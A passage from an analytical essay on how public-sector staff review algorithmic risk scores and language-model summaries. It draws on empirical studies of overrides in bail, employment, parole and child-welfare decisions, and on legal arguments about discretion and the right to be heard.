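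The benefits agency would have a milder form of the selective labels problem. When it stops a payment, it learns that the person was entitled only if they appeal or someone investigates. Many entitled people won't appeal, so a low number of successful appeals is weak evidence that the flags were right. The problem is milder because an officer can establish entitlement afterwards, whereas no one can establish what a detained defendant would have done if released.

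Rambjer applied the same method to 892 caseworkers at the Swedish employment service, using decisions from 2022. The service's algorithm predicted who would find work unaided and recommended programmes for people with poor prospects. If a caseworker reserves programmes for those who need them most, the people left to search alone should find jobs at a high rate. Deviating from the algorithm lowered that rate by 1.3 percentage points, and only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Total employment also fell as deviations increased.

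The Swedish result is striking because the algorithm was weak. It classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification, and the service revised it in April 2023 because of poor performance. Most caseworkers still didn't beat it, but poor prediction on their part may not be the main reason. Caseworkers had to record why they departed from a recommendation for job search assistance. When they cited good job prospects, the job seekers found work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer infers that many of the other deviations had different aims. For instance, a caseworker who deviates to respect a job seeker's wishes will look like a bad forecaster in these data even if they predict well.

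A study of parole in the US state of Georgia is more favourable to overriding. An algorithm there scores people from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision, but officers may choose another level. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off between levels. When officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, new arrests within three years were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower. When they chose lighter supervision, arrests did not change significantly.

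The result for stricter supervision is weak evidence that officers picked the right people, because closer supervision might have reduced arrests for anyone who received it. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers chose riskier people for strict supervision, so the true benefit should be even larger. Their figures only partly support this. The people given stricter supervision had more earlier arrests for violence, but they were also slightly older and had fewer earlier felony arrests than those for whom officers followed the tool. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but unrecorded ones could explain part of the drop in arrests. The lenient overrides are more useful evidence. Officers reduced supervision for 941 people with no detectable harm, although the estimates cannot rule out a rise in arrests of about a percentage point.

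These studies make a good case against letting all staff override the tool on a hunch. They make a weaker case for always following it, because some judges and caseworkers improved decisions by overriding the tool, and a rule strict enough to stop the others would stop them too.

### Whether staff doubt the right outputs

Exception-only review needs staff to be most suspicious where the tool is most likely to be wrong. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment in which people did the reverse. Participants could delegate a prediction to an algorithm or to an equally accurate human, and some could adjust the recommendation afterwards. Two thirds chose the algorithm, and the option to adjust raised that share by 7 percentage points. But participants were less likely to intervene with the least accurate recommendations, so human monitoring made the decisions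 less accurate overall. Sele and Chugunova expect that whether monitoring helps or harms accuracy will depend on how reliable the tool is, how expert the monitor is, and whether the monitor can see and understand the data behind the recommendation.

Showing the tool's confidence does not reliably help. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts, for example of a car accident or an operation, were true. Each account came with a fictitious lie detector's verdict and level of confidence. Participants departed further from the more confident verdicts, especially verdicts that the writer had lied. The researchers had expected them to stay closer to an accurate detector when it was confident. Participants' input made the detector's judgements worse or left them no better.

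This was partly because participants overrated their ability to spot lies. Loconte and colleagues also point to the social discomfort of calling someone a liar, which a benefits officer may feel when a flag implies fraud. In an earlier experiment they describe, a lie detector alone was right 69 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust it. The participants were members of the public doing a task that people are notoriously bad at, so trained officers with a case file might do better. Still, an agency that shows officers the algorithm's confidence shouldn't assume that they will focus their challenges on the uncertain cases.

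Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk calls also get a "mandatory" flag, and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. After the launch, a glitch made some database queries return zeros instead of real entries, so the tool calculated some scores from false data. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

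De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those where the correct score was higher, but around 30 percent of the others. They investigated 66 percent of calls with a mandatory flag, but 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. If workers had followed the screen blindly, a wrong score would have affected their decisions in the same way as a right one.

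In a second paper with nearly the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova were more cautious. The glitch was more likely to affect families with more in their records, because a false zero changes nothing when the entry should be zero anyway. Workers may therefore have responded to serious allegations in a call without suspecting the score. Even so, once investigated, the calls with scores that were too low led to services for the family more often than comparable calls did, which suggests that the workers were right to pursue them.

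In the second paper, workers seemed more inclined to investigate when a mandatory flag appeared by mistake, and those investigations less often led to services. Only 41 calls had a mistaken flag, too few for a firm conclusion. But the finding is some evidence that requiring a supervisor's signature, as agencies that want fewer overrides often do, also discourages the overrides they need.

The hotline workers had what Sele and Chugunova say a monitor needs. They heard the call, they could look up the correct records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that staff hired after the launch might not do as well.

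### When overrides are scarce

Some organisations limit how often staff may override a recommendation, and others have a limit in practice because each override uses up a housing place or a supervisor's time. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out the best way to use a fixed number of overrides. In its model, a default rule gives each place to the neediest household, and a caseworker can override the rule to give the place to a household that would benefit more. She has K overrides for T decisions, and should use one only if the gain in the present case exceeds the value of saving it for later.

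The same reasoning raises the benefits officer's threshold for overriding a flag. Suppose a wrongful payment does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful stop does 3, and she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a flag is wrong. Overriding it has an expected gain of 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.6 units, so if she had unlimited overrides, she should override the flag. Now suppose she has one override left and one more case to come, where an override is equally likely to gain 2 units or nothing. Saving the override for that case gains 1 unit on average, so she should follow the current flag. In the last case, she should use the override if she expects any gain.

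She should be more patient when the gains from overriding are more unequal. If most overrides help a little and a few prevent a disaster, she should hold on to them. If they all help by similar amounts, waiting has little point and she can use them steadily. For a broad class of distributions, Pokharel and colleagues prove that the size of the stakes doesn't change the best rate of overriding, because doubling every gain also doubles the value of waiting.

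They compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers used their own judgement rather than a scoring formula. The researchers reconstructed the usual placement rule statistically and counted departures from it as overrides. When the rule pointed to transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to an emergency shelter instead if people had recently moved out of transitional housing. The odds of an override were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. This could mean that caseworkers used overrides early in the week, as if they had a weekly allowance, but the researchers acknowledge that it could equally reflect cases that build up over a weekend. The records do not show how much any override helped, so we can't judge from them whether caseworkers used their overrides well.

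A hard cap has a serious drawback, which is built into the model. Sooner or later the officer will have to stop a payment she believes should continue, because she has run out of overrides or is saving the last one. In the EU, that would be hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirement that the overseer can override the output "in any particular situation". Limiting the hours officers spend on investigations is easier to defend, because although they will miss some errors, they won't have to approve any they have found.

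### Errors that look ordinary

The main objection to exception-only review is that it can miss mistakes a tool makes in the same way every time. Suppose the benefits tool counts annual holiday pay as regular monthly income, and this causes 60 of the 100 wrong flags. Each of the 60 files shows complete data, a familiar kind of claimant and an income clearly above the limit, and the tool's confidence is high. The mistake has been there since the launch, so the monthly number of flags doesn't jump either. None of the triggers that depend on the tool or its data would go off, and an officer who follows ordinary flags would stop all 60 payments. The Dutch student grant system's misreading of the travel expense rules was this type of error.

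The Swedish employment service had a similar problem in its data. When its staff checked case files by hand, 20 to 25 percent contained notes of a job or full-time study that were missing from the registers. Developers had trained the algorithm on those registers, so many successes appeared as failures in its training data. The algorithm also recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified. Each recommendation would have looked reasonable to the caseworker, and the pattern is visible only when groups are compared. Caseworkers nevertheless offset it by assigning more programmes to people born in Sweden. That reduced employment among the Swedish-born and left it unchanged among immigrants, so correcting the bias case by case did not improve results.

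Supporters of exception-only review can reply that individual reviewers are the wrong people to look for systematic errors. An agency can find these errors by comparing error rates across groups and by fully checking a random sample of flags, including those that nobody thought odd. If officers fully checked a random 50 of the 500 flags, they would on average find six of the holiday pay cases, enough for someone to notice what they had in common. The Swedish hand check shows that this approach can work, but it would be wrong to count it as a strength of exception-only review itself.

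The check is a separate process that somebody has to pay for, and until it finds the fault, another 60 people a month lose money they are entitled to.

The Allegheny evidence also fits the objection better than the reply. The hotline workers compensated for many wrong scores, apparently without identifying the glitch that caused them. They could do this because they considered every call, whatever its score. A displayed score of 12 looks normal even when the correct score is 18, so staff told to follow normal-looking scores would have had no reason to open the records.

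A better tool also makes the reviewer's task harder because people who supervise a reliable system tend to become complacent, over-reliant or too hesitant to challenge it. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) calls this tendency the *control problem*. If the benefits tool improved until only 5 of its 500 flags were wrong, an officer would read 99 correct flags for every wrong one and get little practice at recognising a mistake. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that organisations should, with few exceptions, keep such tools out of high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task. They also favour dividing the work so that people handle the parts they do better than the tool.

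This suggests that the benefits agency should let software apply as many of the triggers as it can. A program can detect a birth date in the future, a score close to the cut-off or an unusual type of claimant, and send those files to an officer, so she doesn't have to hunt for doubtful cases among hundreds of sound ones. But no program can find a decisive fact that is missing from its data. The agency will learn about a broken leg only if an officer opens a file that didn't look suspicious, or if the affected person gets the chance to tell someone.

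## Treating the output as a starting point for judgement

Under discretionary review, an officer at the invented benefits agency reads every flagged file and can compare the tool's income figure with the payslips. She may then catch the holiday pay error that exception-only review missed 60 times a month. But reading 500 files takes far more time than accepting ordinary flags, and staff who override freely often do worse than the tool, as the bail study found. A better argument for the position starts from what the agency owes the person, regardless of whether staff or the tool forecasts better.

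### Judging a person on their own case

*Individual justice* is the idea that a decision about someone should rest on the facts of their own case, not only on what happened to people who resemble them. Binns applied it to algorithms in 2020. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen summarise the point that a mathematical model can't capture every relevant aspect of a local situation, so an algorithm can't truly decide case by case. It infers something about one person from characteristics they share with a group.

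Suppose the benefits tool flags 50 people whose working hours change from month to month, and 40 of them no longer qualify. All 50 look alike in the tool's data, so each gets a score of 80 percent. If the agency acts on the score alone, 10 people lose money they are entitled to because the other 40 no longer qualify. More data would split the 50 into smaller groups, but the tool would still score each person based on the record of similar people.

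Officers generalise too when they accept a payslip, because they rely on their experience that payslips are usually genuine. But if this claimant had earned more, her payslip would show a higher figure, whereas her score would be 80 percent whether she qualified or not. So the agency has good reason to look for evidence like the payslip before it stops someone's rent money, even if its scores are accurate on average.

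The argument doesn't support every use of discretion. If an officer sets the score aside because, in her experience, people with irregular hours tend to hide income, she has only replaced one generalisation with another based on less data.

### The rule against fettering discretion

English administrative law, which controls how public bodies use their powers, contains a similar idea. Its rule against *fettering* discretion stops officials from giving away a choice the law has given them. An official may follow a policy in ordinary cases but must stay willing to depart from it when someone gives her a good reason. Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, argues that this rule and related ones are flexible enough to handle many of the problems predictive algorithms raise.

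If a statute lets an agency's officers continue a payment in cases of hardship, an instruction to stop every payment with a score above 80 percent would fetter that power, just as a rigid written policy would. Officers could still give the score a lot of weight. The rule against fettering has no effect where the law leaves no choice. If payment ends above a certain income, for example, the officer can only establish what the income is. The rule binds public bodies, so it is little help to someone refused a loan by a bank.

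English courts have not imposed a general duty to give reasons, but where officials must give them, Oswald thinks using an algorithm is unlikely to excuse a lower standard. The record should show whether the official disagreed with the output and, if she followed it anyway, why. An agency that asks for reasons only when staff override the output would miss cases where they disagreed with it but followed it.

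Staff can't explain why they disagree with a tool they don't understand, and publishing the whole model doesn't help much. When Oswald wrote, police in Durham had a tool with more than 4.2 million decision points to help custody officers choose offenders for a rehabilitation programme. Oswald recommends the simpler step of explaining, when the result appears, exactly what the algorithm does and doesn't predict.

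### From the file to the decision

In practice, discretionary review can follow five steps. In this example the claimant cleans offices and her hours vary:

1. The officer reads the file before she sees the score. It contains three payslips and a letter showing that a second job ended in May.
2. She records a provisional view. The payment should continue because average income is below the limit, and she is fairly sure.
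3. She opens the output. It gives an 85 percent chance that the claimant no longer qualifies, and lists the second employer as the main factor.
4. She looks for the reason for the difference, and finds that the tool's data still show the second job as current.
5. She continues the payment, and notes when the job ended and where the letter is.

The written view in step 2 makes it possible to tell afterwards whether the output changed anything. It may also make the officer more careful, since people who have to answer to others show less automation bias, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite.

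Step 4 is the hardest, because officers and outputs can differ for several reasons that call for different responses.

| Why they differ | Example | What the officer should do |
|---|---|---|
| One has a fact that the other lacks | The second job has ended, or the tool has a new employer's record that is not in the file | Check the fact and correct whichever is wrong |
| They answer different questions | The score predicts income over the next year, but the law asks about this month | Answer the legal question and treat the score as background |
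| They weigh the same facts differently | Both have the same payslips, but the officer thinks the claimant seems honest | Be suspicious of her own view, because formulas have usually beaten experts at this |

She also has to decide how much the output should change her view. Suppose that after reading a file she thinks the claimant is as likely to qualify as not, and that scores this high are four times as common among people who no longer qualify as among people who do. If the tool used separate information that she hasn't seen, she should multiply the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, which is an 80 percent chance that the claimant no longer qualifies. But if the tool used only the payslips she has just read carefully, the score adds little, and moving to 80 percent would count the same payslips twice. Most cases fall in between, so she needs to know which records the tool used.

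Another difficulty is that the agency's officers receive only flagged files, so an officer who opens one already knows what the tool recommends, even if the screen hides the score. To keep the first reading independent, the agency would have to mix in unflagged renewals without marking which are which. Adding 500 a month would double the reading, but officers would also find some of the cases the tool missed, which they can't do by reviewing only flagged files.

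### How far outputs move experienced staff

Research suggests that working professionals often hold on to what they already thought. The usual argument for hiding the output at first assumes the opposite problem, *anchoring*, which is the tendency to make estimates close to a number seen beforehand. If officers anchor on scores, a review that starts with the score will mostly confirm it.

Selten and colleagues tested how 124 Dutch police officers responded to AI recommendations. Each officer read up to three short scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) in which they had to help close off the area. A mock AI system predicted the offender's escape route and recommended one of two locations. Some recommendations matched what an officer's professional intuition would suggest, and others went against it. Across 294 responses, officers trusted and followed recommendations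 that matched their own judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust.

An officer should have more confidence in advice that matches her own view, because two judgements that agree each give some support to the other. But if contrary advice never influences her, the system can't correct her mistakes. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers who stick to their judgement may catch faulty recommendations, but that a fair system will struggle to correct biased officers.

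Prejudice can also affect which advice people accept. In earlier experiments cited by Selten and colleagues, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They did not defer blindly to the algorithm, but they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs is called *selective adherence*. The participants treated a human expert's advice in much the same way, so replacing the algorithm with a colleague would not solve the problem. It is less certain how far trained officials do the same.

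The evidence that better explanations help is weak here. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system on retired police officers and members of the public. The combined explanations raised the former officers' trust without improving their decisions, and no version helped people trust the system to the right degree.

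In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with a selective American university to test how much it matters which score admissions officers see. The university received 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle. The researchers built two models that predicted admission about equally well but were trained on past decisions from slightly different years. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73 percent of applicants, and the average gap for those applicants was about two points. For each application, the researchers chose at random which score the officers would see.

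Among applicants with two different scores, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw, and that the data rule out an effect much above one percentage point. But only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of one percentage point would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

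The experiment also can't show why the scores had so little effect. Officers may have ignored them, or used them but disregarded small differences. The university had presented the score as a rough signal and used no cut-off, so the result may not hold where an organisation presents the output as a recommendation.

Staff can feel bound by an output that they don't believe, so their own accounts of how much it affects them may be unreliable. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, and watched most of them work. Several said that the risk score never changed their decisions. One of them then switched a recommendation from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score, although the score was below the level at which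 investigation is mandatory. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it".

### Before or after the provisional view

Two studies of child welfare teams in Colorado come closest to showing how the order of judgement affects decisions. In both places, teams of social workers meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Both used tools that score a child from 1 to 20 on the predicted risk of being removed from home within two years.

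Douglas County told its teams to reach a view before opening the score, so they first read and discussed the family's history and the new report. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts covering 207 reports, from teams with and without access to the tool. They found only two decisions that a score had changed. In one, a team had decided to close a physical abuse report, but a score of 16 made a caseworker reconsider some unexplained cuts. In the other, a team was going to close a sexual abuse report because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 led them to alert the colleagues handling that case.

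Otherwise, how a team treated the score depended on whether it matched their own judgement. They accepted matching scores without question and found mid-range scores uninformative. When a score conflicted with their judgement, they explained what was wrong with the tool. Some explanations relied on facts the tool lacked, such as that a family was already working with a social worker. Others were guesses about how much weight it gave to alcohol, and some staff didn't know which records it used. Teams that look for faults only in scores they disagree with will miss faults in the rest.

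These transcripts date from soon after the tool's launch, and the teams knew researchers were recording them. They don't show whether the teams were wrong to resist. But they do show that when staff record their own view first, they may then use the output only to confirm it.

The other county, one of the largest in Colorado, introduced the score earlier. One team member read out the new report, another (usually the supervisor) read out the score, and the team then discussed the case until everyone agreed. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial there with 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022 (*Better Together?*, 2025). Teams could see the score for roughly half of the families. For the others, the screen showed nothing and the meeting went ahead as before.

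Grimon and Mills then looked at hospital records. They combined six measures that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. Where teams had access to the score, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Admissions involving injuries fell by 21 percent (p = 0.068). The share of children with the most extreme levels of harm fell from about 1.5 percent to 0.6 percent. These effects are important if they are real, but the main result is only just statistically significant. They had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them.

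Surprisingly, teams with the score achieved this improvement by choosing different children to investigate at each level of risk. They investigated more of those who later turned out to be in danger and fewer of those who were doing well, but did not investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring children.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history. The tool summarised past records that staff could already look up, but it had no access to the new report. The teams' notes suggest they focused more on things the tool did not cover, such as a recent change at home. The gains were largest in complicated cases and in those where staff had said they were unsure.

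Neither study varied the order, so the earlier score may not have caused the difference between their results. The counties, teams, tools and outcomes measured also differed. Both studies found that investigations did not rise with the score.

Both procedures had staff read the new report before they saw the number, so neither study supports starting with the output. Once staff have read the report, when to show them the output depends on its purpose. If it condenses a long record that staff have no time to read, showing it before the discussion could direct their attention to what the record leaves out. If it recommends a result, as the benefits tool does, it is safer for staff to record a view first. An officer can read a renewal file in full, and her note gives the agency evidence of real review, which Uber lacked in Amsterdam. To avoid the Douglas County problem, the agency should also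 ask her to identify what would have to be true for the output to be right, and to check that before she dismisses it.

### When the output is a summary or a draft decision

Language models can now summarise a case file or write the whole decision letter, including the reasons, for an officer to approve. The experiments above used scores or simple recommendations, so their results don't transfer directly. Eiermann and colleagues list tools that analyse written allegations and family circumstances among the developments that could change how staff respond.

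An officer given a score still has the file and can compare the two, but a summary tends to replace the file. If she reads only the summary before forming her provisional view, she has already seen the output, so recording her view first no longer protects her independence.

In the earlier broken-leg case, the flagged income was a compensation payment that the law disregards. The file is 40 pages long, and the letter that proves this is on page 31. According to a language model's summary, the claimant received 6,000 euros in March, the amount is above the income limit, and she did not report it. All three statements are true, so an officer who checks each one against the file will find nothing wrong and will stop the claimant's payments. To discover the omission, the officer has to read all 40 pages and look for what the summary left out, but the summary was meant to save her that reading.

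An odd score at least gives her something to react to. The Douglas County teams sometimes guessed the score before opening it, and they discussed it most closely when it contradicted their expectations. An omission is harder to notice, because the officer can't be surprised by the absence of a letter she doesn't know about. Fluent writing makes it harder still, because a few well-ordered paragraphs seem complete in a way that a number doesn't.

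The facts that decide a case are often easy to leave out of a summary. Kawakami and colleagues describe hotline workers who discounted a string of earlier reports because they believed the parents were reporting each other during a dispute. A summary that mentioned "six previous reports" could be accurate and still make the family look dangerous. In another case, the risk score seemed high because of the father's records, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In Douglas County, caseworkers gave little weight to a parent's drinking until a child said the parent was driving drunk. A summary that recorded only "alcohol use" would omit the drunk driving.

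A draft decision also supplies the officer's reasons. Oswald cites an English case in which a minister setting a prison term had to show "how his mind is working", and argues that the same could apply to officials who use algorithms. If an officer signs reasons that a model wrote, the letter shows how somebody could justify the decision, but not that she found those reasons convincing or considered any others.

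Even so, language models could improve this kind of review. A model that reads all 40 pages may find the letter that a hurried officer would miss and a scoring tool could not read. The agency could have officers read the documents that determine eligibility and note their view before opening the draft. It could also require the model to link every factual statement to a page, list the documents it did not use, and set out the best case for continuing the payment as well as the case for stopping it. The list of unused documents is especially useful because it shows the officer what may be missing. These precautions are sensible, but an agency should test them on files where it knows what the summary left out.

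### Inconsistency, bias and questions that are not predictions

The main objection to discretionary review is that it brings back the problems algorithms were supposed to reduce. Two officers may read the same file and decide differently, and either may be prejudiced. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Albright of a bail reform in Kentucky, in which risk scores set a recommended default. Judges overrode the default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

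Discretion had the opposite effect in Allegheny County. According to Lee and colleagues, Cheng's research team found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated, and that hotline workers' judgement narrowed it to 9 percent. Grimon and Mills found that seeing an algorithm's score can also reduce disparities in staff decisions. Teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children when they didn't have the score, but at similar rates when they did. Only 170 Black children took part in the trial, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The effect of discretion on bias evidently varies from place to place, so an agency can't assume that its own staff will reduce it.

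The objection about inconsistency is strong, but it makes the algorithm seem less arbitrary than it is. Once an organisation has installed a tool, two people with identical data will get identical scores, but those scores can depend heavily on which tool it chose. In the admissions experiment, both models were defensible, yet the difference in training years was enough to change most applicants' scores. An applicant who got a 4 instead of a 6 had no better explanation than someone who happened to get a strict officer. The tool applies the same arbitrary choices to everyone, which makes them harder to see but easier to correct for everyone at once.

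Another reply is that some of the decisions staff make are not predictions. The tools in Allegheny County and Colorado predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years, but staff have to decide whether to investigate the current report now. Some of the workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed valued the longer view, but others thought it had little to do with the child's immediate safety, which they saw as their job. The law may also require or rule out an investigation, whatever the score is. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, staff have to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and they should not investigate a family with a long history if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect as the law defines it.

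Even where the aim is to prevent harm, high risk does not always mean that intervening will help much. If investigators visited a family last month, another visit may achieve little, even for a child with a score of 20. This may be why the Colorado teams improved results without following the scores more closely.

Other considerations concern fairness to the person. Lee and colleagues report that judges in Virginia who received risk scores for sentencing were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. Stevenson and Doleac studied the reform and found none of the improvement in public safety that its designers had expected. A judge who thinks that a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same offence may accept the prediction completely and still give the younger defendant a shorter sentence. Someone who cares only about preventing crime will count that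 leniency as an error.

This reply justifies less discretion than its supporters sometimes want. It supports an officer who applies a legal test or a value the law allows her to consider, but not one who simply thinks she can forecast better than the tool. The officer should therefore record which of these she is doing. If she continues a payment because stopping it would leave a family homeless, she isn't disputing the tool's prediction about their income. But she needs to know that they are behind on the rent, and a renewal file may not include that.

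## Answering to the affected person

An officer who wants to know whether a family is behind on the rent can ask them. In the counterpart role, she does this before she decides anything. At the invented benefits agency, the role has five parts:

1. She tells the claimant what the agency proposes to do and why.
2. She asks what the file lacks or gets wrong.
3. She weighs the reply and checks what she can.
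4. She changes the result if the reply justifies it.
5. She gives reasons that deal with what the claimant said.

A courtesy call lacks the fourth part, and a standard refusal letter lacks the fifth. If a claimant says that her second job ended in May, staff can answer her by writing that the employer reported wages for June and that she has sent nothing to contradict this. A letter that just repeats that her income is too high doesn't answer her.

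### A blank address field

Suppose the tool flags a claimant because her address field is blank. Many past claimants with blank fields had moved abroad and no longer qualified. Her field is blank because she left a violent partner and the population register now withholds her address.

Under exception-only review, the missing entry would trigger a closer look at the file, but that wouldn't explain it, because the protection exists to keep the address out of files like this one. An officer who reads every document has the same problem, but the claimant can explain the entry's absence in one call.

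In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), someone who rents out a home to tourists proposed a procedure for handling flags. The authority would contact a flagged person before issuing any warning, explain why, and discuss whether the flag is a mistake. If it is, a reviewer would stop the system from flagging that person again.

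The officer telephones because a letter might go to the claimant's last known address, where her former partner may still live. Once the officer is sure she is speaking to the claimant, she explains that the tool flagged her because the agency has no address for her. The claimant says that her address is protected, and the officer doesn't ask for it. The officer confirms with the register that the address is protected and that the claimant still lives in the country. She then continues the payment and has the address field marked as protected. Without that mark, the tool would flag the claimant again next month and she would have to explain again.

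Before the call, the officer had no reason to think this flag more likely to be wrong than any other, so she put the chance that it was wrong at 20 percent. The register's reply raised that to nearly 100 percent. The claimant had given the officer something to check, so she didn't have to be persuasive. If another claimant says that the money in his account was a loan from a friend but has no papers, the officer has to judge whether he is telling the truth, which people tend to do badly. She should treat his claim as a lead and ask whether the friend can confirm it.

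### Different reasons for hearing people

Several arguments support the role, and they don't all require the same thing. The oldest is the right to be heard. *Big Data and Due Process* says that in the Anglo-American tradition, a government may not take away someone's liberty or property without giving that person a chance to know the allegations, answer them, contest the evidence and appeal. This right doesn't depend on how often the answer changes the result. An officer who has found the tool correct in her last 200 cases still owes the next claimant a hearing. But due process binds governments, so an applicant rejected by a private lender needs another legal basis for being heard, such as Article 22(3) of the GDPR where the decision is fully automated.

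Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, explained why automation strains this right. American agencies traditionally made general rules in public, with broad participation, and applied them to individuals after notice and a hearing. Each procedure made up for the limits of the other. An automated system does both at once, because the programmers' version of a rule also decides individual cases. For example, nobody consulted the public about how the benefits tool treats holiday pay, and a claimant who learns only that her income is too high can't dispute the decision because she doesn't know which payment the agency counted or how.

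In Tyler's model of procedural justice, which Yurrita and colleagues summarise, people's behaviour depends heavily on whether they think the procedure was fair. They are more likely to comply and cooperate with public decisions they see as legitimate. An agency could value this cooperation for its own convenience, and in principle a hearing that never changed a result could produce it.

Almada argued in 2019 for contestable systems, which are built from the start so that people can challenge their output. On this view, human intervention protects people's dignity and corrects the machine's errors. Contesting a decision differs from *recourse*, which means changing your circumstances to get a different result. Telling a claimant that she would qualify if she worked fewer hours is advice about recourse, and it is useless if she already works fewer hours than the agency thinks. She needs an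 officer who can see which record caused the tool to flag her, correct that record and run the tool again. Some people will want to challenge the whole system, which a single officer can't settle.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) looked for an argument for human judgement that would still hold as machines improved. They expected the usual argument, that people catch errors machines miss, to weaken. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves, which they call *role-reversibility*. A juror could one day be a defendant, unlike a machine. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

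In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. The strength of this reply depends on which end matters. An agency that wants decisions to take hardship seriously could design its tool to give heavy weight to avoiding wrongful stops, but if the aim is for people to be judged by an equal, there is no obvious substitute.

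Role-reversibility supports the counterpart role less than it may seem to, because the argument is about who decides. Jurors listen to a defendant but don't discuss the case with him, and an officer who reads only the file could also need benefits one day. The argument is most convincing for criminal punishment, where mercy has a recognised place, whereas an officer doesn't need mercy to check correctly whether an address is protected.

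### When a process seems fair

There is less evidence about the people affected by decisions than about the staff who review them. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that research on human control usually focuses on the professional who uses the system, and less on whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision.

Most studies of perceived fairness have compared a human decision-maker with a fully automated one, and people usually prefer the human. Only a few have tested what happens when an organisation adds a human to an automated process. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reviews three of these. Two found no significant gain in perceived fairness, one when a person supervised every decision and the other when a person supervised only those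 where the system's confidence was low. The third, by Nagtegaal, found that a human who evaluated the output could make simple decisions seem fairer. For complex decisions, the gain appeared only when participants could compare the arrangements directly.

One of the two studies without a gain was an earlier experiment on loan approvals by the same research group. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, reports that explanations and a chance to appeal improved participants' views of the procedure and of the information they received. There was no evidence that human oversight improved these views. This favours the counterpart role over a supervisor whom the applicant never meets.

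The 2025 study used a different case, a system that Amsterdam designed to help find illegal holiday rentals but had not put into use. Yurrita and colleagues first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes, then surveyed 223 people online. Each survey participant read one of eight versions of a scenario in which a city sends a homeowner a warning. The system decided alone in half of the versions, while in the rest it screened the reports and an official evaluated its output and decided. The versions also differed in the type of model (probabilistic or rule-based) and the data (public registers or camera footage).

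Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the person) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). An official's involvement raised all three ratings, although the researchers had not planned the integrity test in advance. The differences were large, with the official's involvement accounting for about 32 percent of the variation in ability ratings and 18 percent in benevolence ratings. But on average, participants didn't find either arrangement benevolent, rating it −0.49 with an official and −1.68 without one on a scale from −3 to 3.

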